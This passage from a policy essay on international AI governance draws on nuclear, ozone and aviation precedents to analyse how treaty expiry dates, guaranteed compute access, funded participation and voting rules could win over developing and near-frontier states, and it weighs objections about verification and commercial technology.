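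If a limit on AI development has an expiry date, states give up less future development, and those without frontier AI can bargain over its renewal. Non-nuclear states had this leverage in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal. If members had renewed it for a fixed term instead of indefinitely, those states could have bargained again when the term ended. But an expiry date also leaves everyone who relies on the limit uncertain whether it will last.

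Other states have reason to fear losing access to AI models and computing power, since Washington cut off foreigners from two Anthropic models in June. Guaranteed access would address that fear, but the nuclear fuel bank shows that the conditions matter as much as the supply. States distrusted fuel offers that required them to give up enrichment, but none voted against a fuel reserve without that requirement.

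AI is harder to stockpile than fuel, because a reserve of chips would be outdated within a few years. An international body could instead hold copies of model weights, which a host state could not later withdraw, but the weights could then be stolen from one more place. Providing computing power is simpler. The ozone fund's first budget was $240 million, which at 2025 prices would buy about 480 clusters of 16 H100 chips, or three or four for each member of the Group of 77. That would help universities run and study existing models, but would not bring any country close to the frontier. Chatham House suggests that countries pool their computers, which would also make them less dependent on a promise from Washington or Beijing.

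The easiest remedy is to give states a share in rule-making. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework, written with the UN's scientific panel, for testing frontier models. Costa Rica has suggested a more modest start by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports (Chatham House).

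A seat is of little use to a government that cannot afford to take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Paying for delegates and technical staff would cost far less than any transfer of technology. More members would also mean more possible vetoes if the body ran on consensus, so the standards would be safer with a panel that can vote, like the ozone fund's committee.

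None of these designs would persuade a government that refuses all international authority. They address the objections of near-capable states and states without developers, so they are useful mainly once the host states have agreed.

### Objections to the forecast

States that object to a rule by appealing to rights may only be seeking money. That was at least partly true in the ozone case, and it would make objections to AI rules easier to resolve, because payment is easier to arrange than equality. But money was never under discussion in the nuclear vetoes, and it is hard to name a sum that would have made Pakistan accept a smaller stockpile than India's. Negotiators could find out whether money would settle an objection by making a funded offer early. If the objector accepts, the rule survives at a modest price, and otherwise negotiators know they need to change its terms. The risk is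 that paying one objector encourages others to claim objections of principle in order to be paid.

Frontier host states may also let developing countries lead the opposition. China, India and Israel could keep quiet in the fissile material talks while Pakistan took the blame for blocking them, and China has good reason to let others speak first against AI inspections. Russia has begun to make the same arguments as developing countries. In September its UN mission complained that Western members of the Security Council would use their numbers there to secure their lead in AI, at the expense of more inclusive bodies (RAPSI, 2026). Russia, a permanent member with a veto, now objects to discrimination as well as demanding national control.

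This objection weakens forecasts of who would speak against a rule more than forecasts of whether it would pass. If China wanted to stop an inspection treaty, it might leave the objecting to Pakistan or Brazil, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the veto was over development rights. Meeting the developing countries' demands first would force any host state that still objected to do so in its own name.

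The most serious objection is that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to a commercial technology. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that nuclear control had a clear goal and dealt with components that were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Governments do not agree on what makes an AI system safe, and training is becoming cheaper. Checking compliance would probably require deep access to private models and code, which they think companies and governments are very unlikely to grant. They conclude that the United States would be foolish to bind itself while rivals cheated or caught up.

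Much of this concerns whether a treaty would work, but it also explains why Washington would refuse one. If nobody can verify a rival's promises, a host state gains little safety from the rule and risks losing its lead. This argument is strongest against promises about how a model behaves and weaker against limits on large training runs, which are easier to verify because they need thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers. Amodei has since asked for systems that let states verify each other's commitments, so at least one developer's chief executive may be willing to accept verification.

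The comparison includes commercial goods as well as bombs. Governments objected to rules on seabed minerals, CFCs and reactor fuel on grounds of rights and future development. Civil aviation is an even closer match for AI testing duties. A few countries build most of the world's airliners, yet the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards by a two-thirds vote of its council. No single government can veto a standard, but a state that cannot meet one can report the difference instead of complying. Other states may then refuse to recognise its certificates.

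Where AI differs from nuclear weapons, the nuclear record probably makes the forecast too optimistic. Only a few states ever seriously wanted the bomb, so most had little to lose by forgoing it. Nearly every government wants AI for its economy, hospitals and armed forces, so many more states would have something to lose from a cap or a chip limit. Some that accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty without complaint might refuse an equivalent for computing power.
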